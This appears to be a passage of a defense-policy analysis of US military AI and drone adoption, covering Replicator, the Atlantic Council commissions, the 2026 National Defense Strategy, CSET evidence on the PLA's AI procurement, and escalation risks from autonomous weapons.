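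The Pentagon could decide quickly when its leaders insisted, but it may have chosen systems too quickly. Some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials selected them, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Others were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. William Hartung, a fellow at the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft and favors a more restrained foreign policy, called the delays "totally predictable". He thought the more important question was how to test new technology properly before buying it in bulk.

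Replicator gives the commission's thesis mixed support. Two officials who had worked on the program told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause of its poor results. The services required the team to use existing types of contract, a committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. Portfolio management could have fixed the last of these problems. But the missing software for controlling large groups of different drones was unfinished, so in that area the United States had an innovation problem as well as an adoption problem.

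The program continues as the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on larger attack drones. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said his forces were using the program in simulations and live exercises, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*, published in December 2025. A separate program, Drone Dominance, buys small drones. Hicks and Sherman see the original program's survival under a new administration as a sign of success. It shows that officials of both parties want such weapons, but it doesn't make up for the missed target.

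A cheap attack drone called LUCAS is better evidence for bridge money. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 through a fund for getting new technology into production. McNamara and colleagues had counted a proposed increase in that fund as progress toward their recommendation. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year after the contract. However, its designers had copied a proven Iranian drone, and it is unclear how many the company can make.

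### When buying faster isn't enough

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identified eight kinds of barrier to military AI: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Procurement reform mainly addresses bureaucracy and can help with some of the others.

The Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones shows how culture can make a program fail even when it has its equipment. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could, problems that a faster contract would not have fixed. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, spending more than a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on it, partly because officers had few ways to report that it wasn't working. Steckler's own squadron won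 an award in 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea.

Technical limits constrain small drones more than large aircraft, which can carry more computing power. The best object-recognition models that can run on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Manufacturing is another constraint. Chinese products make up 90 percent of the US commercial drone market, and US manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. In the first phase of Drone Dominance, a Ukrainian company working with a British partner beat all its American competitors.

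Software that runs on computers the military already has can spread much faster. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its internal platform for generative AI, 54 days after the order to launch it. By August 2026, the platform had 1.7 million active users, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). The claim that the Pentagon adopts technology too slowly is therefore now too broad. It applies better to autonomous weapons than to office software, which needs no factory and which staff can try at little risk.

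The commission listed a cautious, compliance-minded workforce among its challenges, but most of its measures of success count contracts, companies or budget lines, and none tracks whether soldiers trust a system enough to use it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update that the Navy already had, over doubts about relying on it in combat.

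Steckler recommended modernizing the Pentagon's testing while keeping it rigorous. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff and 80 percent to the budget of its operational testing office. With fewer tests, an update might reach a ship sooner, but the captain would have even less reason to trust it.

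## 2024–2026: software, new strategy advice and the evidence on China

The warship captain who put off the AI update already had the software, so buying it faster would not have helped. Forward Defense's second commission looked more closely at what happens to software after the Pentagon gets it. In *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*, McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025) argued for "software-defined warfare", in which a military improves its weapons mainly by updating their software rather than replacing their hardware.

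Starling-Daniels was again program director, not an author. Esper returned as a co-chair, with Christine Fox, a former acting deputy defense secretary, and Mung Chiang, the president of Purdue University.

### From buying software to keeping it useful

McNamara and colleagues expected US forces to fight any war this decade mostly with equipment they already have. American factories could not meet wartime demand, and expanding them would take years. New software can reach an existing ship or aircraft much sooner. In one of their hypothetical examples, a weapon fails to detect enemy drones, so its developers make the problem their top priority and greatly improve the weapon within weeks.

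They made nine recommendations:

1. **Data and AI tools:** Collect data in a form that developers can use, and give teams across the Pentagon shared tools for building and running AI models.
2. **Connections:** Require standard interfaces between systems, and have one office in each service test the links in simulations.
3. **Testing:** Build digital test facilities, keep tracking systems after they enter service, and explore letting experienced companies certify their own products.
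4. **Commercial software:** Make officials justify any decision to build custom software.
5. **Requirements:** Exempt most software from JCIDS and revise priorities as users try each version.
6. **Money:** Let any funds for a software program pay for any work on it.
7. **Measurement:** Track how quickly and reliably programs deliver updates.
8. **Training:** Teach leaders and operators how commercial firms develop software.
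9. **Engineers:** Recruit experienced software engineers to advise the offices that buy and use it.

The first recommendation is the most important for AI. According to McNamara and colleagues, many Pentagon AI projects end as prototypes that share no code with one another, and new leaders often start over. They wanted, for example, an Army division that needs target-recognition software to start with infrared data the Pentagon has already prepared.

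The estimate that the US military would generate 352 terabytes of data a day in 2025 starts from a 2017 estimate of 22 terabytes and assumes that the volume doubled every two years. It gives a rough idea of the scale, but not of how much of the data is useful for training AI.

The funding proposal addresses a problem that the first commission had mostly not dealt with. Pentagon rules separate money for development, purchase and maintenance. This works for a ship, but a single software update may involve all three if it adds a feature, requires a new license and fixes a fault. Officials can spend months or years arguing over which money to use, and if they requested the wrong kind, they may have to ask Congress to move it.

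The testing proposal also fills a gap in the first commission's work, but self-certification would give companies a large say in whether their own products are ready. Twenty of the 21 industry commissioners came from companies that sponsored the work. McNamara and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to help set the thresholds, but that safeguard weakened two months later, when the Pentagon made deep cuts to its operational testing office.

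The online edition, *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (2025), includes targets for the measurements. Programs should release updates more than once a week, repair critical faults in less than a day, and have more than 80 percent of users rate the software as highly valuable. Fewer than 10 percent of changes should disrupt the system, though the edition notes that this target depends heavily on the type of software. A program with weekly updates could come close to that limit and still disrupt its users about five times a year, which may be tolerable in an office but not during a missile attack.

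Asking users what they think is better than counting contracts. But none of the eleven measures specifically tracks how often an AI system gives a wrong answer, and software may mistake a bus for a missile launcher without having any programming fault.

Many of these complaints are old. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) reprints a table of 37 earlier studies that a Pentagon advisory board had compiled by 2019. The Pentagon did adopt a more drastic version of one recommendation when it abolished JCIDS five months after the commission reported.

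### Her advice in July 2025

The Trump administration was then preparing a new National Defense Strategy, and Starling-Daniels published her own advice for it. In *A US strategy to win the next conflict*, Starling-Daniels (2025) set out five priorities:

- defend the US homeland
- compete with China around the world
- adapt the armed forces to AI and autonomous systems
- protect US satellites and be able to disrupt an enemy's
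- deter nuclear and other strategic attacks on the United States

The section on the third priority is Starling-Daniels's most direct signed writing on military AI. She wanted the Pentagon to work out how uncrewed machines and AI fit into "combined arms", the practice of using different kinds of forces together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Infantry can protect tanks from soldiers hiding in buildings, for example, while the tanks provide heavier firepower. She thanked Aaron Brady, an Air Force officer and attack pilot, for his input on the section.

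She proposed a "high-low mix", in which a small number of expensive crewed aircraft, ships or vehicles direct many cheap autonomous ones. Drawing on work by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, she divided equipment into four groups:

- **Expendable:** munitions that forces use once.
- **Attritable:** cheap machines whose loss matters little.
- **Risk-tolerant:** mid-range uncrewed machines that a commander would like to keep but can accept losing.
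- **Survivable:** costly equipment and people that need protection.

The extra categories give a commander more choices. For example, they could send a risk-tolerant drone to look for coastal air defenses where they would not send a crewed aircraft. But Starling-Daniels did not suggest how many of each type to buy, and she acknowledged that the US military lacked both the right mix and a plan for using it against the PLA.

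Her position on AI had become more careful since 2021. She now wrote that human judgment, older equipment or simpler machines might be better in some situations. She called for more testing, listed trust in AI as a critical issue, and warned against "brittle dependencies" on autonomous systems. In 2021, she and her co-authors had accepted fully autonomous combat systems and discussed their limits much less. The war in Ukraine had also given her much better evidence that cheap drones matter, although she cautioned that a war across the Pacific would be very different.

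The companion brief, *A pivot to China—not Asia* (Starling-Daniels, Brady and Luetkefend, 2025), gives more attention to industry. It recommends spare capacity in supply chains and preparations for mobilizing industry in a long war. It also calls for cheap uncrewed aircraft and vessels, and more attention to uncrewed machines that can deliver supplies under fire. It does not mention AI.

To pay for this, they would cut armored brigades, large surface warships and short-range fighters, and review the number of aircraft carriers. This list is bolder than the one from 2021, but it still has no prices. They also suggested that permanently stationing an armored brigade in Poland would improve security at fairly low cost, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal to cut such brigades.

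Starling-Daniels and colleagues mainly argued that China competes with the United States everywhere, through ports, mines and space facilities in Africa and Latin America as well as its forces in Asia. They therefore wanted US commanders in every region to have a role in competing with China. In Africa and Latin America, they wanted small special operations teams rather than large conventional forces.

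### What the administration chose

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, dated 23 January 2026, put the homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and China second. The 2018 and 2022 strategies both put competition with China first, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* The 2026 strategy does not call China a strategic competitor or mention Taiwan.

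Starling-Daniels had also called homeland defense the Pentagon's most important obligation, so the administration's order of priorities is closer to hers than it first appears. They differ more on what homeland defense covers. She concentrated on countering missiles and cyberattacks and protecting satellite ground stations and defense factories, and warned that large deployments to the southern border would be expensive and distract from other work. The administration included missile and cyber defense, but also emphasized the border, drug traffickers, Greenland and the Panama Canal.

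| Subject | Her July 2025 briefs | The 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| China | Compete worldwide | Deter it in the Indo-Pacific and keep adversaries out of key places in the Western Hemisphere |
| AI | Combine it with crewed forces, with more testing | One mention, as a technology for defense industry |
| Drones | Buy many cheap ones and defend against the enemy's | Defend against them |
| Industry | Prepare for a long war and mobilization | Rebuild production as one of four main tasks |
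| Europe | Supply intelligence, command and logistics while allies provide most of the troops | Give "critical but more limited" support |
| Contact with the PLA | Not discussed | Widen it to help prevent clashes and escalation |

The Department of War promised a defense along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, strong enough to make an attack fail. This is close to the position of Starling-Daniels and her co-authors, who had wanted more US forces and bases in the same area.

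The 2026 National Defense Strategy ranks China second to the homeland. In the US Army War College podcast *The 2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), the retired Pentagon strategist Frank Hoffman still expected more resources to go toward countering China because it is the larger problem. But he thought the strategy made a poor case to Congress for closing the gap between the military's tasks and its budget.

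The single reference to AI is a weak result for someone who had asked for a plan to reorganize combat forces around it. The Pentagon was not necessarily neglecting AI, since it had just given its staff generative AI through GenAI.mil. Public versions of the strategy are also short, usually because they summarize a longer classified document, but CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* says it is unclear whether the administration produced a classified version this time.

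### Is the United States falling behind?

The software commission's co-chairs wrote of "significant and widening gaps in US capabilities". The commission's report, the Atlantic Council's *Software-defined warfare* (2025), added that China's focus on AI and other software had helped it advance rapidly. Neither the co-chairs nor the report compared what the two militaries had in use. The report's introduction claimed a US lead in low-cost drones, although Chinese companies dominate even the American commercial drone market.

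Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have looked for better evidence in Chinese documents. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defense industry wrote 16, academics at civilian universities wrote 12, and people with other or unknown affiliations wrote 11. He recorded the concerns and recommendations in each article.

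The Chinese experts thought AI gave the PLA a rare chance to catch up with the United States, but many believed the PLA was still behind. They worried about collecting and managing military data, building advanced sensors, keeping communications working in a major war, and testing AI well enough to trust it. Nurkin and Konaev had reported several of the same problems at the Pentagon, which makes it harder to argue that bureaucracy is holding back only one side.

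Bresnick acknowledged that the articles' writers may not have known about secret programs and that censorship may have removed some criticism. He also counted recommendations for future work as signs of current weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable, but experts in any country recommend improvements to things that already work. The articles also stop at the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared.

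*China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of public requests for proposals that the PLA issued between January 2023 and December 2024, concentrating on AI for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* reports that the PLA was pursuing AI for every domain of warfare. The requests include drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems that make decisions autonomously, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*.

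These documents are good evidence of ambition, because an army that publishes thousands of requests is doing more than writing theory. But the requests show only what the army wants. A supplier may fail to build it, or may build a prototype that no unit ever uses. The Pentagon's experience with Replicator shows that what soldiers receive can fall far short of a published goal.

Contracts are a step closer to equipment, and CSET researchers also studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, according to CSET's *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026). CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* shows that companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two supplier groups. Two-thirds of these companies had started after 2010. State-owned companies still led the market overall. These findings support the claim,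 which Starling-Daniels and Crouch made without evidence in 2021, that the PLA can draw on commercial technology, but they do not establish that it does so faster than the Pentagon.

The most visible newer evidence is the hardware China paraded in September 2025, including uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside crewed jets. A parade shows that a machine exists, but not how well its software works or how many units can use it. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have had little chance to see its newest systems tested in combat.

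In March 2026, Hoffman said most people put China somewhere between months behind the United States and a month ahead in emerging technologies, including AI. This is one expert's summary of other people's opinions, and it concerns technology in general more than weapons in service. He was more worried about production, and estimated China's shipbuilding capacity at about 100 times that of the United States.

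The danger of the US falling behind is therefore real, and clearest in manufacturing. Public evidence does not show which country leads in military AI that is in regular use. McNamara and colleagues were right that Beijing is investing seriously, but they described a possible US disadvantage with too much certainty.

CSET's procurement study, *China’s Military AI Wish List*, gives some support to faster buying. It argues that the PLA's use of prototypes and short timelines should encourage US acquisition reform. But the researchers also found the PLA seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models trained on American hardware, and they concluded that looser export controls would help China's military. They developed this point in a separate article in April 2026, *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Neither of the two July briefs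 discusses chip exports, so both omit one of the main ways Washington could slow the PLA.

### The danger of moving too fast

Jacob Stokes and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, instead emphasize the danger that racing to field military AI makes accidents and escalation more likely. For example, Chinese software could mistake a group of American surveillance drones for the start of an attack and recommend an immediate strike. If American software is just as fast, officers on both sides may have only minutes to discover the mistake. Each government also has a reason to shorten its testing if it thinks the other is about to deploy first.

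Some Chinese experts share this fear. Those whose work Bresnick studied worried that unreliable AI could start or widen a war, kill civilians or attack friendly forces. They also thought that untrustworthy systems would be less effective. Starling-Daniels and her critics could therefore agree that careful testing can serve military strength as well as safety.

She offered a partial reply, arguing that weak conventional forces can invite a war, so holding back has risks too. In the section on nuclear deterrence, to which her colleague Mark Massa contributed, she recognized that success on the battlefield can be dangerous because an enemy that fears its government will collapse may turn to nuclear weapons. She therefore wanted US war plans to avoid, where possible, targets that would create this fear, and she wanted US nuclear forces that do not have to launch while under attack.

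These are sensible precautions, but she did not apply them to AI. She also undercut them in the same brief by describing China's reliance on satellites for early warning as a weakness the United States could exploit. If US forces disabled those satellites in a conventional war, Chinese leaders might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Software that speeds up both the attack and the response would leave less time to correct that belief.

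In August 2026, after Starling-Daniels had left as director, Forward Defense published a report on AI by Owen Daniels, her co-author on the earlier NATO article. According to the summary on the Atlantic Council's *Defense innovation, industry, & acquisition* page, jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons will probably cut US forces' communications in a major war. Autonomy is most useful to a drone when its communications are cut, but that is also when it is hardest for a person to supervise or stop it.

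The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss such risks. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

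Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

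Without a text, it is unclear what "involved" would require. It could mean that an officer must approve each strike and so has a chance to stop it. It could also mean that an officer only chooses an area, and a drone selects targets there after its radio link fails, when no one can stop a particular attack.
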